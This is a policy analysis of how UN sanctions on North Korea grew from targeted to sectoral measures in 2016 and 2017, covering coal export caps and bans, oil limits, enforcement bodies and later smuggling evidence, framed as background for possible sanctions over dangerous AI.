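# How UN sanctions on North Korea grew from targeted to sectoral in 2016 and 2017, and what that suggests for sanctions over dangerous AI

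## UN sanctions on North Korea before 2016, and the five resolutions that followed

The United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea (the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, or DPRK) in October 2006, five days after the country's first nuclear test. For the next ten years, the sanctions targeted weapons, weapons parts, luxury goods and a list of named people and firms, and mostly left ordinary trade alone. Then, between 2 March 2016 and 22 December 2017, the Council adopted five resolutions (2270, 2321, 2371, 2375 and 2397) that restricted trade in coal, textiles, seafood, oil and machinery. In *The Economic Costs of Trade Sanctions*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) calculate that UN sanctions covered none of North Korea's earlier trade at the start of 2016, 20 per cent of it after the first resolution, and almost 60 per cent by the end of 2017.

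The Security Council has never imposed sanctions over artificial intelligence, so any guess about how such sanctions might develop has to rest on older cases. North Korea is an obvious place to start because sanctions meant to stop two weapons programmes grew to restrict most of the country's trade.

### How the Council binds states

The Security Council's power to impose sanctions comes from Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter. The Council first determines under Article 39 that a threat to the peace exists. It may then order measures short of armed force under Article 41, which can include "complete or partial interruption of economic relations". Article 42 covers the use of force. Sanctions decisions are mandatory for all member states. The UN's *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace* traces this duty to Article 25 and finds it affirmed in Article 48.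 If carrying out sanctions against another state causes a state economic problems, Article 50 gives it only the right to consult the Council about them.

Article 41 allows "complete or partial" interruption of economic relations, which covers both freezing one general's bank account and banning a country's coal exports. The Council could therefore widen its sanctions in 2016 without new legal authority, as long as it had nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States.

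The North Korean resolutions follow a formula. In Resolution 2270, which the United Nations published in full with *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2016), the Council finds that a clear threat to international peace and security continues, invokes Chapter VII and Article 41, and then sets out numbered paragraphs. States must obey a paragraph that opens with "decides", but one that opens with "calls upon" is only a request. *China's Engagement of North Korea* (Su and Saalman, 2017), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives an example from Resolution 2321, in which the Council called upon states to cut the staff of North Korean embassies but did not order it. An order would have fit poorly with China's emphasis on diplomacy.

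A resolution binds governments, so it affects a coal importer in a Chinese port only once Beijing has turned it into customs rules. Wertz (2020), in *Understanding U.S. and International Sanctions on North Korea*, observes that states vary greatly in their will and technical capacity to enforce the sanctions, and in their knowledge of what the resolutions require.

Two bodies oversaw the sanctions. The 1718 Committee, named after the 2006 resolution that created it, consists of the Council's members. It adds people and firms to the sanctions list, rules on exemption requests, examines reports from states, and reports to the Council every 90 days, according to Security Council Report's *Fact Sheet on the 1718 DPRK Sanctions Committee (2006)* (2024). The Panel of Experts, which the Council added in 2009, carried out investigations. It had seven members at first and eight from 2013, and the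 United Nations (2018) describes it as acting under the Committee's direction.

The Panel had no power to compel anyone. In its February 2016 report, issued as a *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2016), it listed its sources as its experts' own observations, information that governments and other informants chose to supply, and public information. Over the year it sent 748 requests for information and 88 follow-up letters, and received 215 responses. It could recommend that the Committee list a firm but could not list one itself. It worked until April 2024, when its mandate lapsed after a Russian veto.

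### Comprehensive, targeted and sectoral sanctions

Comprehensive sanctions ban nearly all trade and finance with a country. Targeted sanctions apply to named people, firms, weapons and weapons-related goods, and governments design them to spare the wider economy. Sectoral sanctions lie between the two. They ban or limit trade in a whole branch of the economy, such as coal or textiles, whoever the trader is. For example, the Council imposes a targeted sanction when it freezes the assets of a coal company that finances missiles, and a sectoral one when it bans all North Korean coal exports, which also cuts off foreign sales by mines with no link to missiles.

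Writers do not use these labels consistently. *Smart Sanctions Revisited*, a 2011 article in *Ethics & International Affairs*, counts trade bans on particular goods as targeted sanctions. Wertz classifies all the Council's measures against North Korea since 2016 as "comprehensive", though he also calls them near-comprehensive, which is more accurate. In their 2017 *Introductory Note to United Nations Security Council Resolutions 2321, 2371, & 2375*, the lawyers Rathbone and Jeydel pointed out that the Council had moved towards a ban on all trade and investment without imposing one, so "sectoral" is the better word.

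Targeted sanctions became popular largely because of what happened under the embargo on Iraq. The Council had used economic sanctions only twice before 1990, as Geiss notes in *A Call for Automatic Suspension Clauses, Periodic Monitoring, and Follow-Up Assessment*. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Council imposed an oil embargo and comprehensive trade sanctions, which began what Cortright and Lopez (2000) call an extraordinary decade of sanctions activism. Antiwar campaigners at first welcomed the embargo as an alternative to fighting. *Smart Sanctions Revisited* describes the widespread malnutrition, epidemics of water-borne disease and collapse of essential systems that followed. The bombing of 1991 had also wrecked much of Iraq's infrastructure, so the embargo was not the only cause. But it went on for years with no end in sight, and researchers increasingly doubted that economic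 damage, however great, made a government comply.

Critics complained that comprehensive sanctions hurt the wrong people and did not work. Targeted sanctions were meant to solve both problems by putting pressure on the decision-makers. The Council began to discuss the idea in 1993, and every sanctions case after 1994 was targeted, according to the Sanctions and Security Research Program's *Getting Smarter About Sanctions* (2012). Governments then worked on the details in a series of expert meetings, from the Interlaken Process to the Stockholm Process, whose report reached the Council in February 2003, according to Uppsala University's *UN Sanctions against Iraq*.

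In *Refinement and Reform in UN Sanctions*, Cortright, Lopez and Gerber (2001) credited the Council with designing sanctions better and paying more attention to civilians. They also listed three weaknesses in the new sanctions, all of which North Korea would later test: rival agendas among the five permanent members, poor compliance by other states, and the UN's lack of any standing capacity to monitor and enforce.

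### The measures of 2006 to 2013

Resolution 1718, of October 2006, was a targeted resolution of the kind the reformers had wanted. The Council restricted trade in military goods and in "dual-use" items, meaning civilian goods that can also be used in a weapons programme. It set up procedures for inspecting suspect ships and provided for asset freezes and travel bans on people and firms that it or the Committee would name. It also banned the sale of luxury goods to North Korea, which Wertz explains as an attempt to stir discontent among the elite. The Council did not define luxury goods, so each exporting country had to decide for itself. Later resolutions gave examples, such as jewellery and yachts.

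The Council tightened this framework three times. After the second nuclear test, in 2009, resolution 1874 widened the arms embargo, though states could still sell North Korea small arms until 2016. After a rocket launch in December 2012, resolution 2087 strengthened states' rights to seize and destroy suspect cargo. After the third nuclear test, in February 2013, resolution 2094 added financial sanctions on the weapons programmes. The two resolutions of 2013 together added only seven people and eight entities to the blacklist, according to the summaries in the United Nations' *Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1718 (2006)*. In Wertz's reading, the Council in these years generally avoided restricting any part of the economy that had no direct link to the weapons.

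An earlier case gave some reason to expect a lot from financial sanctions. In 2005, before any UN sanctions, the United States labelled Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau, a money-laundering concern over its North Korean business. The authorities in Macau froze about $25 million, and banks in other countries began closing North Korean accounts for fear of being labelled too. But the measure reached that far because banks needed access to the American financial system, and a UN blacklist carries no equivalent threat.

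By early 2016 the Panel of Experts had found no sign that North Korea meant to give up its nuclear or missile programmes, and it wrote of "serious questions about the efficacy of the current United Nations sanctions regime". It documented how companies kept operating after the Committee listed them. Ocean Maritime Management, a shipping firm listed in July 2014, renamed and reregistered its ships, sailed them under foreign flags and hired out its crews. Other listed companies placed agents inside foreign firms or used diplomats as couriers and fixers. The weapons programmes were also buying high-end commercial products abroad. According to *States Adopt New North Korea Sanctions* (Philipp 2016), the Panel concluded that payments evading the financial sanctions had contributed directly to the rocket launch of December 2012.

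The verdict also covered how other states applied the sanctions. Only 42 of the UN's 193 members had reported on how they were applying resolution 2094, and 90 had never reported under any of the North Korean resolutions. Seven of the states the Panel had to chase for reports had sat on the Security Council in 2015. That year, only one country reported inspecting and seizing an arms-related shipment linked to listed firms.

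The Panel's evidence suggests that the main problem with targeted sanctions was that most countries never really applied them, and the Panel called for stronger enforcement and more names on the list. Wertz gives a reason to doubt that this would have been enough. North Korea's economy grew modestly in these years, helped by deepening trade with China, and the growing cross-border traffic gave its agents better ways to evade financial controls and buy key parts. Enforcing a blacklist also meant picking out banned shipments from a number of ordinary ones that grew every year.

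### What North Korea sold, and to whom

North Korea's exports in 2015 were worth $2.93 billion, a small sum for a country of some 25 million people. Minerals made up 46.1 per cent of the total, up from 4.4 per cent in 1998, according to Korea Development Institute figures in *Exports of mineral resources backs N. Korea's economy* (The Korea Times, 2016). Most of these minerals were coal. Between 2010 and 2015, coal sales to China brought in about a third of North Korea's export revenue in an average year, according to *Why Did March 2016 U.N. Sanctions Not Curb China's Imports of Coal* (Lawrence, Manyin and Hammond, 2017), a note for the US Congress. China bought 97 to 98 per cent of the coal North Korea exported. Textiles and seafood were the other big earners. Su and Saalman report that textile exports had been growing since 2011 while mineral exports had been shrinking since 2013, so a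 ban on minerals alone would have missed the growing part of the export trade.

Estimates of China's share of North Korea's total trade in 2015 range from about 60 to just over 90 per cent, mostly because some count trade between the two Koreas and others don't. Su and Saalman get 61.5 per cent with that trade and 88 per cent without it. Nearly all of it passed through the Kaesong Industrial Complex, a zone just inside North Korea. According to figures collected in North Korean Economy Watch's *DPRK – China Trade in 2015*, 124 South Korean factories there employed almost 55,000 North Korean workers. South Korea shut the complex in February 2016, three weeks before the Council adopted Resolution 2270. OECD figures show China's share rising from 64 per cent in 2015 to 88 per cent in 2016. From then on, the effect of a UN trade ban would depend largely on how strictly Chinese customs officers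 enforced it.

North Korea's trade was already shrinking before the 2016 sanctions. One South Korean institute put the fall in trade with China in 2015 at 14.7 per cent, and attributed it to a collapse in coal and iron ore prices, a slowing Chinese economy and new Chinese environmental rules on coal. Comparisons that use 2015 as the baseline therefore start from a low level of trade.

### The five resolutions

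Wertz rightly dates the turn to sectoral sanctions to Resolution 2270, in which the Council accepted that it could ban a country's main export because of what the money might pay for. The change was not obvious at the time. Only three of the resolution's roughly fifty paragraphs restricted trade in coal, metals and aviation fuel, and the headlines of the UN's press release mentioned cargo inspections, aviation fuel and "rare minerals" but not coal. A loosely worded exemption for people's livelihoods also kept the coal ban from having an immediate effect. In most of the other paragraphs, the Council extended its old approach by adding names to the sanctions list, widening the arms embargo, and ordering the closure of North Korean bank branches abroad and the expulsion of diplomats who helped with evasion. It also ordered states to inspect all cargo going to or from North Korea, and in Resolution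 2321 it suspended most scientific and technical cooperation.

Su and Saalman counted the days between each nuclear test and the resolution that followed: 5 in 2006, 18 in 2009, 23 in 2013, then 56 and 82 for the two tests of 2016. In February 2017, they suggested that the longer talks might reflect growing caution in Beijing. But later that year, the Council took only eight days to respond to the sixth test with a ban on textiles and a limit on oil. The table gives the dates of tests and launches in Korean time.

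| Resolution | Adopted | Test or launch that prompted it | Days to adoption | Main new measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2270 | 2 March 2016 | Fourth nuclear test, 6 January 2016; rocket launch, 7 February 2016 | 56 from the test, 24 from the launch | Ban on coal and iron exports, with a livelihood exemption; ban on gold and rare earth exports; ban on aviation fuel supplies |
| 2321 | 30 November 2016 | Fifth nuclear test, 9 September 2016 | 82 | Yearly cap on coal exports; ban on copper, nickel, silver and zinc exports |
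| 2371 | 5 August 2017 | Intercontinental missile launches, 4 and 28 July 2017 | 32 from the first, 8 from the second | Full ban on coal, iron, lead and seafood exports; no additional workers abroad |
| 2375 | 11 September 2017 | Sixth nuclear test, 3 September 2017 | 8 | Ban on textile exports; cap on refined oil and freeze on crude oil supplies; no new work permits |
| 2397 | 22 December 2017 | Intercontinental missile launch, 29 November 2017 | 23 | Ban on most remaining exports; tighter cap on refined oil; ban on supplies of machinery, vehicles and metals; return of workers by the end of 2019 |

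## Banning exports, from coal to almost everything North Korea sold

Almost all the Council's export bans of 2016 and 2017 follow the same pattern. North Korea may not sell the goods, directly or indirectly, from its territory, through its nationals or on its own ships and aircraft, and every other state must stop its nationals from buying them. The bans apply whether or not the goods came from North Korea, which makes it harder for a trader to pass off North Korean coal as foreign coal in transit. This wording would also have banned Russian coal shipped through a North Korean port, so the Council wrote an exception for it.

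Coal went through three versions of the ban in seventeen months.

### Coal with a livelihood exemption

In paragraph 29 of Resolution 2270, the Council banned exports of coal, iron and iron ore but let states go on buying them in transactions "determined to be exclusively for livelihood purposes" and unrelated to raising money for the weapons programmes. The paragraph does not specify who makes that determination, define a livelihood purpose or require evidence. A state could buy coal on these grounds without notifying anyone. Other exemptions in the same resolution were much tighter. To charter a ship to North Korea on livelihood grounds, a state had to notify the 1718 Committee in advance, show that the voyage would earn no revenue, and explain how it would prevent abuse.

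Countries could therefore apply the same resolution very differently. In June 2016, more than three months after the vote, the Philippine Bureau of Customs' *United Nations Security Council Res. No. 2270 (2016)* (2016) informed the country's port collectors of the new sanctions. Its summary listed coal and iron as banned and left out the livelihood exemption, though the full resolution was attached. China, which bought nearly all the coal North Korea exported, relied on the exemption. Chinese customs recorded imports of about 22 million tonnes in 2016, up from just under 20 million in 2015.

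Even a strict customs service would have struggled to apply the livelihood test, because coal sales earn foreign currency, and an importer in a Chinese port can't find out whether North Korea's government will spend it on grain or on missile parts.

### How the coal cap worked

In November 2016, the Council replaced paragraph 29 with paragraph 26 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2321 (2016)* (2016). The new paragraph kept the livelihood wording, required that no one linked to the weapons programmes take part in a sale, and capped the amount of coal that all states together could buy. From 1 January 2017, the cap was 400,870,018 dollars or 7.5 million tonnes a year, whichever was lower. A separate cap of 53,495,894 dollars or 1,000,866 tonnes covered the period from the vote on 30 November to the end of 2016. Iron and iron ore kept the old exemption without any cap.

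For both caps, dividing the dollar limit by the tonnage limit gives about 53.45 dollars a tonne, so the drafters had evidently started from an average price in some earlier period. North Korea would reach the dollar limit first if the price were higher than that, and the tonnage limit first if it were lower. At a price of *p* dollars a tonne, the most it could earn from coal exports in a year was the smaller of 400.87 million dollars and 7.5 million × *p*.

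| Price per tonne | Limit that binds | Most coal all states could buy | Most North Korea could earn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $40 | Tonnage | 7.5 million tonnes | $300 million |
| $53.45 | Both | 7.5 million tonnes | $401 million |
| $80 | Money | 5.0 million tonnes | $401 million |
| $100 | Money | 4.0 million tonnes | $401 million |

The Council set the cap to cut the income available to the weapons programmes. The money limit meant that a rise in the coal price would bring North Korea nothing extra. With that limit alone, North Korea could have made up for a fall in the price by selling more coal, which the tonnage limit ruled out.

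The Council also had importing states report only their tonnage. The Panel of Experts estimated each month's average price from trade data, and the Committee's secretary multiplied tonnage by price and published the result. Because the calculation did not use invoices, a buyer could not import more under the cap by understating what it had paid.

The limit's weakness was slow reporting. States had 30 days after the end of each month to report their purchases, and the Panel had up to 30 days to estimate the price. The secretary was to warn all states when purchases reached 75 per cent and 90 per cent of the yearly limit, and to tell them to stop buying at once at 95 per cent. If China had kept buying at its 2016 pace of about 1.9 million tonnes a month, with coal at 80 dollars a tonne, it would have used about 76 per cent of the limit by the end of February. But it could have waited until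 30 March to report its February purchases. By the time the first warning went out, another month's coal would have taken the total to about 14 per cent over the limit. The delay mattered less than it might have because there was a single dominant buyer, China, which could add up its own purchases.

The short cap for December 2016 came with no useful warning, because the first reports were not due until the end of January. Chinese customs recorded about 2 million tonnes in December, twice the tonnage limit. At 80 dollars a tonne, those imports would have been worth roughly three times the money limit, which would have allowed only about 670,000 tonnes. Some of the cargoes were presumably under contract or already at sea when the Council voted, and the resolution gave them no grace period.

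On 18 February 2017, China's Ministry of Commerce announced that it would suspend imports of North Korean coal from the next day until the end of the year. China, the only buyer that mattered, had gone far over the cap in the first month, but in 2017 it probably stopped well short of the limit. At December's pace, it would have bought a little over 3 million tonnes in the first seven weeks of the year, and the cap allowed about 5 million at 80 dollars a tonne.

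### The full ban

In August 2017, the Council dropped both the livelihood exemption and the cap, and banned North Korean coal exports outright in Resolution 2371. Rathbone and Jeydel call this "the next logical step". All fifteen members voted for the resolution (UN Security Council, 2017).

A full ban is much easier to apply than either of the earlier versions. A customs officer no longer has to judge how the seller will use the money or know how much coal other ports have taken that year. The officer only has to establish that the coal is North Korean, and smugglers have since concentrated on hiding its origin.

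### The other products

The Council banned other exports alongside coal, usually a few products at a time. From Resolution 2371 on, it gave traders time to finish contracts they had already signed.

| Resolution | Products banned besides coal | Time allowed for existing contracts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2270 | Gold, titanium ore, vanadium ore, rare earth minerals; iron and iron ore, with a livelihood exemption | None |
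| 2321 | Copper, nickel, silver, zinc, statues | None |
| 2371 | Iron and iron ore without exemption, lead and lead ore, seafood | 30 days, to 4 September 2017 |
| 2375 | Textiles | 90 days, to 10 December 2017 |
| 2397 | Farm produce, machinery, electrical equipment, earth and stone, wood, ships | 30 days, to 21 January 2018 |

In the first round, the Council put the strictest bans on the products that earned North Korea the least. It banned gold and rare earths without a livelihood exemption, but gave one to coal, the biggest earner. In November 2016 it added copper, nickel, silver and zinc, again without a livelihood exemption. It also banned statues, unless the Committee approved the sale in advance. A North Korean state studio had built monuments for several African governments.

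The textile ban covers fabrics and "partially or fully completed" clothing. The mention of partly made clothing matters because many Chinese firms sent cloth to North Korea for sewing and took the garments back. The Committee could approve exceptions case by case. Importers had 90 days to bring in goods under existing contracts and 135 days to report the details to the Committee.

In the last round, the Council began identifying banned products by their codes in the Harmonized System, the numbered classification that customs services use around the world. The codes appear in paragraph 6 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397 (2017)*. They leave less room for dispute than words do, but they also show exactly where a ban stops. "Food and agricultural products", for instance, means three chapters, which cover vegetables, fruit and nuts, and oil seeds. The same paragraph closed a gap in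 the August seafood ban by clarifying that North Korea also could not sell fishing rights to foreign boats.

Governments estimated how much most of these bans would cost North Korea. The United States expected Resolution 2321 to cost it about $800 million a year, $700 million from coal and $100 million from the four metals. When the Council adopted Resolution 2371, diplomats put the loss at about $1 billion, or a third of all exports: some $400 million from coal, $300 million from seafood, $250 million from iron and $110 million from lead. According to the United Nations account of the September meeting, Japan's ambassador said the textile ban would cost North Korea another $800 million.

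The estimates add up to almost $2.7 billion, or about 91 per cent of the $2.93 billion that North Korea exported in 2015. That fits the claim by Nikki Haley, the American ambassador, that 90 per cent of the country's exports were fully banned after Resolution 2375. The December resolution therefore had little left to ban, perhaps $300 million a year on the 2015 figures. Once all the bans were in force, they covered products that had made up about 88 per cent of North Korea's earlier exports. This is slightly below Haley's figure, probably because of a different base year.

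The revenue estimates are best read as upper limits. The $400 million estimate for coal in August 2017 is the full value of the yearly cap, but China had already stopped buying for the rest of that year. The $800 million estimate for textiles is based on their sale price. Where a Chinese firm had supplied the cloth, North Korea earned only the payment for sewing it, so the ban cost the government much less than $800 million in foreign currency.

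The Council listed what North Korea could not sell and left everything else legal, so exporters moved into goods that were not on the list. Human hair and wigs are now among the main goods in North Korea's trade with China, which came to about $238 million in August 2026, according to Chinese customs data reported in *North Korean trade with China rises 3.7% in August* (Sokolin and Hou, 2026). The next month, North Korea doubled its sales to China of an alloy and carbon additives for steelmaking, according to *North Korea boosts exports linked to steelmaking, fuel imports from China* (Sokolin, 2026).

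### Joint ventures and the Russian coal exception

Many North Korean exporters had a foreign partner who supplied capital, equipment and customers. In Resolution 2371 the Council banned new joint ventures and further investment in existing ones. Five weeks later, in Resolution 2375, it told states to close existing ventures within 120 days, by 9 January 2018, unless the Committee approved them. It singled out non-profit public utility projects as candidates for approval. Haley argued that the ban would keep out the foreign knowledge, technology and investment that the weapons programmes needed, so the measure had a purpose besides cutting revenue.

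The Council exempted by name two sets of projects that North Korea shares with neighbours holding a veto. These were the existing hydroelectric plants it shares with China, and a port and railway that Russia runs with it at Rajin, also called Rason, in the far north-east.

Resolution 2270 made an exception for foreign coal shipped through the North Korean port of Rajin, and every later round of sanctions kept it. Rajin stays free of ice in winter, when Vladivostok and Russia's other eastern deep-sea ports freeze over. A Russian company, RasonConTrans, holds a 49-year lease on one of its three piers, and Russian-gauge track connects the port to the Russian border. To use the exception, the buyer's government must confirm from credible information that the coal came from outside North Korea and passed through only for export, and must notify the Committee in advance. The deal must also not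 raise money for the weapons programmes.

It is hard to check from outside whether traders respect those terms. 38 North's *Coal Exports from Rason at Highest Levels in Years* (2025), which analyses commercial satellite images, reports that the pier was mostly empty of coal from October 2023 until coal began to reappear in April 2024. On 2 June a cargo ship some 190 metres long docked there, apparently the first since before the pandemic. NK Pro's *Cargo ship docks at Russian coal terminal in North Korea* reports that it had sailed in without transmitting its position. By April 2025 the pier held a large amount of coal, but 38 North could not tell whether it was Russian or North Korean, because satellite images don't show where coal was mined. The ship's hidden voyage is suspicious, since there is no need to hide a legal shipment of Russian coal from the Committee, but it doesn't prove that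 the coal was North Korean.

### What North Korea still sells

After the bans, North Korea's recorded exports fell to about $240 million in 2018, less than a tenth of their 2015 value. Most of that fall is surely real, because some 20 million tonnes of coal a year had gone openly through Chinese customs, and that trade could not all have continued in secret. But official statistics are a poor guide to what replaced it, because smugglers do not declare banned goods and customs officers do not record them. Berger (2018), in *Recent Activity at Nampo*, noted that information about the coal and iron trade had become much worse since the bans, and argued that evasion was keeping the exporters in business.

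Berger, drawing on the Panel of Experts, describes the basic method of smuggling coal. A ship bound for a North Korean port switches off its transponder, the device that broadcasts its identity and position to other ships, and keeps it off along the coast. After loading, it may sail to a port in a neighbouring country, usually China, and wait outside while its operators falsify the cargo's papers. Other crews transfer the coal to a second ship at sea. In Resolution 2397, less than five months after banning coal outright, the Council was already complaining of "deceptive maritime practices" in the coal trade.

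The smuggling has risen and fallen since then. 38 North's *A Snapshot of North Korea's Supply Chain Coal Activity* (2019) reports that in early 2019 far fewer ships than before were calling at Nampo, the main coal port on the west coast, but the coal stores on the wharf stayed well stocked. That October, eight North Korean ships, several of them loaded with coal, lay at anchor in Chinese waters off Ningbo-Zhoushan. The Panel published a photograph of the scene, which Nichols, in *Photos capture North Korea ships sanctions busting in Chinese waters*, took as a sign of lax Chinese enforcement. *Project Sandstone Report 6*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, also describes a large fleet delivering coal to China in a coordinated operation.

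The longest known interruption in coal shipments came during the pandemic, when North Korea closed its own borders. The UN Panel of Experts (2021) reported that shipments appeared to have largely stopped from late July 2020. They later resumed. The coal stores at Nampo began to grow again in late 2023, and large ships have regularly loaded there since February 2024.

South Korea's National Intelligence Service estimates that North Korea exported about 1.5 million tonnes of coal in 2025. An opposition lawmaker released the figure, reported in The Korea Times' *N. Korea exports 1.5 mil. tons of coal in 2025 despite sanctions* (2026), and added that North Korea was believed to be labelling coal as Russian to sell more of it to China and elsewhere. If the estimate is roughly right, the illegal trade is about 7 per cent of what China bought in 2016 and a fifth of the 2017 cap's tonnage limit.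 At $80 a tonne, it would bring in $120 million a year, though probably less because buyers of illegal coal can demand a discount.

The true figure may be higher. In June 2026, the Citizens' Alliance for North Korean Human Rights (NKHR), a group in Seoul, and Data Desk, a British research group, published a report on the mineral trade. Their count of large ships in satellite images of five North Korean ports rose from 783 in 2019 to 3,756 in 2025, and at Nampo alone from 554 to more than 3,000, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026), a Reuters story. The researchers also identified 47 ships they consider high-risk, according to All Eyes on Wagner's *Sailing Sanctions* (2026), a summary of the report.

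NKHR calls the 1.5 million tonnes a "bare minimum". It reasons that a bulk carrier holds about 39,000 tonnes, so the estimate implies fewer than 40 shipments in a year, which looks low for such busy ports. This argument depends heavily on the size of the ships, because ships a quarter as large would need more than 150 voyages to carry the same coal.

The port counts are weak evidence about coal shipments. They include every large cargo ship, whatever it carries, and a ship in port may not be loading anything. They also record sightings rather than voyages, so one ship that waits three weeks for a berth can be counted in several images, and the total rises if satellites pass over more often.

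A separate study avoids the last of these problems by counting ships per image. Johnson (2025), in *Quantifying Increases in Maritime Activity in Information-Denied Environments Using Open-Source SAR Data*, used a simple program to find large ships in 494 radar images of the river at Nampo taken between 2015 and 2025. In 52 images checked by hand, the program was off by less than one ship per image on average. Traffic in 2025 was 200 to 300 per cent above the 2015 to 2019 level, so the growth that NKHR found is real, though smaller on this measure. Johnson had to leave out January and February, when river ice makes the program miscount, and the radar cannot detect small ships or identify cargo.

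Johnson's results give three further reasons for caution about coal. Total traffic hardly changed between 2015 and 2019, while the legal coal trade peaked and then collapsed, so the number of ships on the river is a bad measure of coal exports. Activity at the bulk and container terminals dipped in 2019, so comparisons with that year exaggerate any later increase. The number of ships near the oil terminal has risen by more than 350 per cent from its pre-2020 level, so some of the extra traffic is probably bringing fuel in.

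From the radar images, Johnson dates the large increase in traffic to 2022, when North Korea was starting to emerge from its pandemic isolation. That was two years before Russia vetoed the renewal of the Panel of Experts in March 2024, so the end of the Panel cannot have started the rise. It may well have made smugglers bolder, and NKHR alleges that the illegal trade has accelerated since then.

Ship-tracking data are better evidence on that point because they follow particular ships. Ships under sanctions made 25 visits to foreign ports in 2025, up from four in 2019, although the fleet had barely grown. Suspected transfers between ships at sea reached 91, the most in eleven years, according to Lloyd's List's *North Korea's sanctioned fleet more active after UN watchdog goes dark*. Ships that hide their position well do not appear in such data, so part of the increase could come from crews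 taking less trouble to hide, which would itself suggest that they are less afraid of being caught.

NKHR also interviewed 22 people, including former prisoners and officials. It concludes that companies tied to the defence ministry run almost all of the coal trade and pass the earnings to the military and security agencies. If the same companies ran the trade in 2016, very little of the coal China bought under the livelihood exemption could have met the exemption's terms.

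Some of the trade may now pass through Russian ports. Sokolin (2026), in *Uptick in North Korean ships at Russian port suggests coal smuggling scheme*, used the positions ships broadcast to find that at least 13 North Korean ships, several of them under sanctions, sailed near a coal terminal in the Russian Far East within about a month in the autumn of 2026. Sokolin thinks they were probably there to disguise exports of coal or other goods. A stop at a Russian terminal would make it easier to sell North Korean coal as Russian.

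## Limiting oil and banning machinery

The Council used export bans to try to cut the income that paid for North Korea's weapons, an approach called revenue denial. It also used input denial, cutting off the goods, technology and fuel that a weapons programme needs. Before 2016, it had mostly applied this to arms and dual-use items. It then extended input denial to aviation fuel, oil in general, and finally most machinery, vehicles and metals, all of which civilians also use.

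### Aviation fuel

In Resolution 2270, the Council banned the supply of aviation gasoline, jet fuel and kerosene-type rocket fuel. The 1718 Committee could approve individual deliveries for essential humanitarian needs, and foreign airports could still fuel passenger planes for a flight to North Korea and back.

In *Sanctioning Kerosene and Jet Fuel in North Korea*, Hayes, von Hippel and Cavazos (2016) argued that the ban on jet fuel would mainly hurt people who lit their homes with kerosene, which is almost the same product, rather than the military. They estimated that in 2010 the country used 66,700 tonnes of the two fuels, including 32,200 tonnes for the military, 16,000 for civilian transport and 18,000 for urban households. North Korea's own refineries made 28,200 tonnes a year from imported crude. If refined imports stopped, the military would have first claim on that output, which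 would meet almost 90 per cent of its needs and leave nothing for anyone else. Rocket launches use so little fuel that the country could make its own, from coal if necessary.

The 2010 figures are rough, but the argument holds as long as the military gets priority and the refineries keep receiving crude oil. The supply of crude depended on China.

### The oil limits of 2017

After the sixth nuclear test, the United States proposed a ban on all oil sales to North Korea. Its draft, which Human Rights Voices published alongside the adopted text, covered crude oil, refined products, natural gas liquids and condensates (very light oils that come up with natural gas). The United States gave up the full embargo to win Chinese and Russian votes, according to Fox Business' *U.S. Eases U.N. Measure on North Korea*.

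In Resolution 2375, the Council capped oil sales to North Korea and banned only natural gas liquids and condensates, which the country hardly used but could have substituted for some of the oil. The cap on refined products, such as petrol, diesel and heavy fuel oil, was 500,000 barrels for the last three months of 2017 and 2 million barrels a year after that. No state could sell North Korea more crude than it had sold in the twelve months before the vote.

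The limit of 2 million barrels a year never took effect. Ten days before it was due to start, the Council replaced it in Resolution 2397 with a limit of 500,000 barrels a year, the amount it had allowed in September for a single quarter. It also replaced the freeze on crude with a yearly limit of 4 million barrels, or 525,000 tons, on what all states together could supply. The freeze had set no figure and had not required states to report amounts. Chinese customs had not published its total crude exports to North Korea since January 2014, so outsiders could not have checked whether China was complying. Resolution 2397 required suppliers to report their crude deliveries every 90 days.

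For refined petroleum products, the Council copied the design of the coal cap, including its system of warnings. Suppliers had to report every 30 days and name everyone involved in a sale, and the Committee had to publish monthly totals for each country. Sales were allowed only to support people's livelihoods, a test that had proved hard to apply to coal. The Council left out the coal cap's limit on the value of sales because the aim was to restrict the fuel itself.

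Under a limit set in barrels, the amount of energy North Korea can import depends on which fuels it chooses, because a barrel of petrol contains less energy than a barrel of diesel. Von Hippel and Hayes (2017) made this point in *Impact of UNSC Resolution 2375 on DPRK Oil Imports*, but doubted that North Korea could change its mix quickly, since its existing vehicles and equipment need particular fuels.

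### Where the "90 per cent" cut comes from

The US Mission to the United Nations' *UN Security Council Resolution 2397 on North Korea* (2017) put the total cut in refined imports at 89 per cent. It started from an estimate that North Korea had imported 4.5 million barrels of refined products in 2016:

(4.5 − 0.5) ÷ 4.5 = 0.89

Other reports used a baseline of 8.5 million barrels because they also counted crude oil. BloombergQuint's *Sanctions to Cut North Korea Fuel Imports as Crude Keeps Flowing* (2017) gives the American breakdown as 4.5 million barrels of refined products and 4 million of crude. The size of the cut depends heavily on the baseline.

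| | Estimated yearly imports before the limits | Yearly limit set in Resolution 2375 | Yearly limit set in Resolution 2397 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refined products | 4.5 million barrels | 2 million (56% less) | 0.5 million (89% less) |
| Crude oil | 4 million barrels | About 4 million (no cut) | 4 million (no cut) |
| All oil | 8.5 million barrels | About 6 million (29% less) | 4.5 million (47% less) |

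"Nearly 90 per cent" is therefore right for refined products, but the limit on oil as a whole allowed a little over half of earlier imports. Some news reports mixed the two baselines. In September 2017, for example, the South China Morning Post wrote that the limit of 2 million barrels would cut refined fuel imports from 8.5 million, which would have been a reduction of 76 per cent.

The figure of 4.5 million barrels is uncertain, and the American government gave no source for it. According to UN customs data in The Express Tribune's *China reluctant to cut off oil to North Korea*, China sent 6,000 barrels of oil products a day in 2016, or about 2.2 million a year. If that had been the whole trade, the September limit would have cut it by less than a tenth. But von Hippel and Hayes believed that many shipments never appeared in customs records, so they estimated how much fuel North Korea's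 vehicles, generators and other equipment were likely to need. Their upper estimate for 2017 was 5.17 million barrels, which makes the American figure plausible.

### Why the Council did not ban crude oil

About 90 per cent of North Korea's crude came from China through a 30-kilometre pipeline between the border cities of Dandong and Sinuiju, according to the South China Morning Post's *It supplies 90 per cent of oil to North Korea*. The pipeline's operator said it carried 520,000 tonnes a year, so a cap of 525,000 tons did not reduce that supply.

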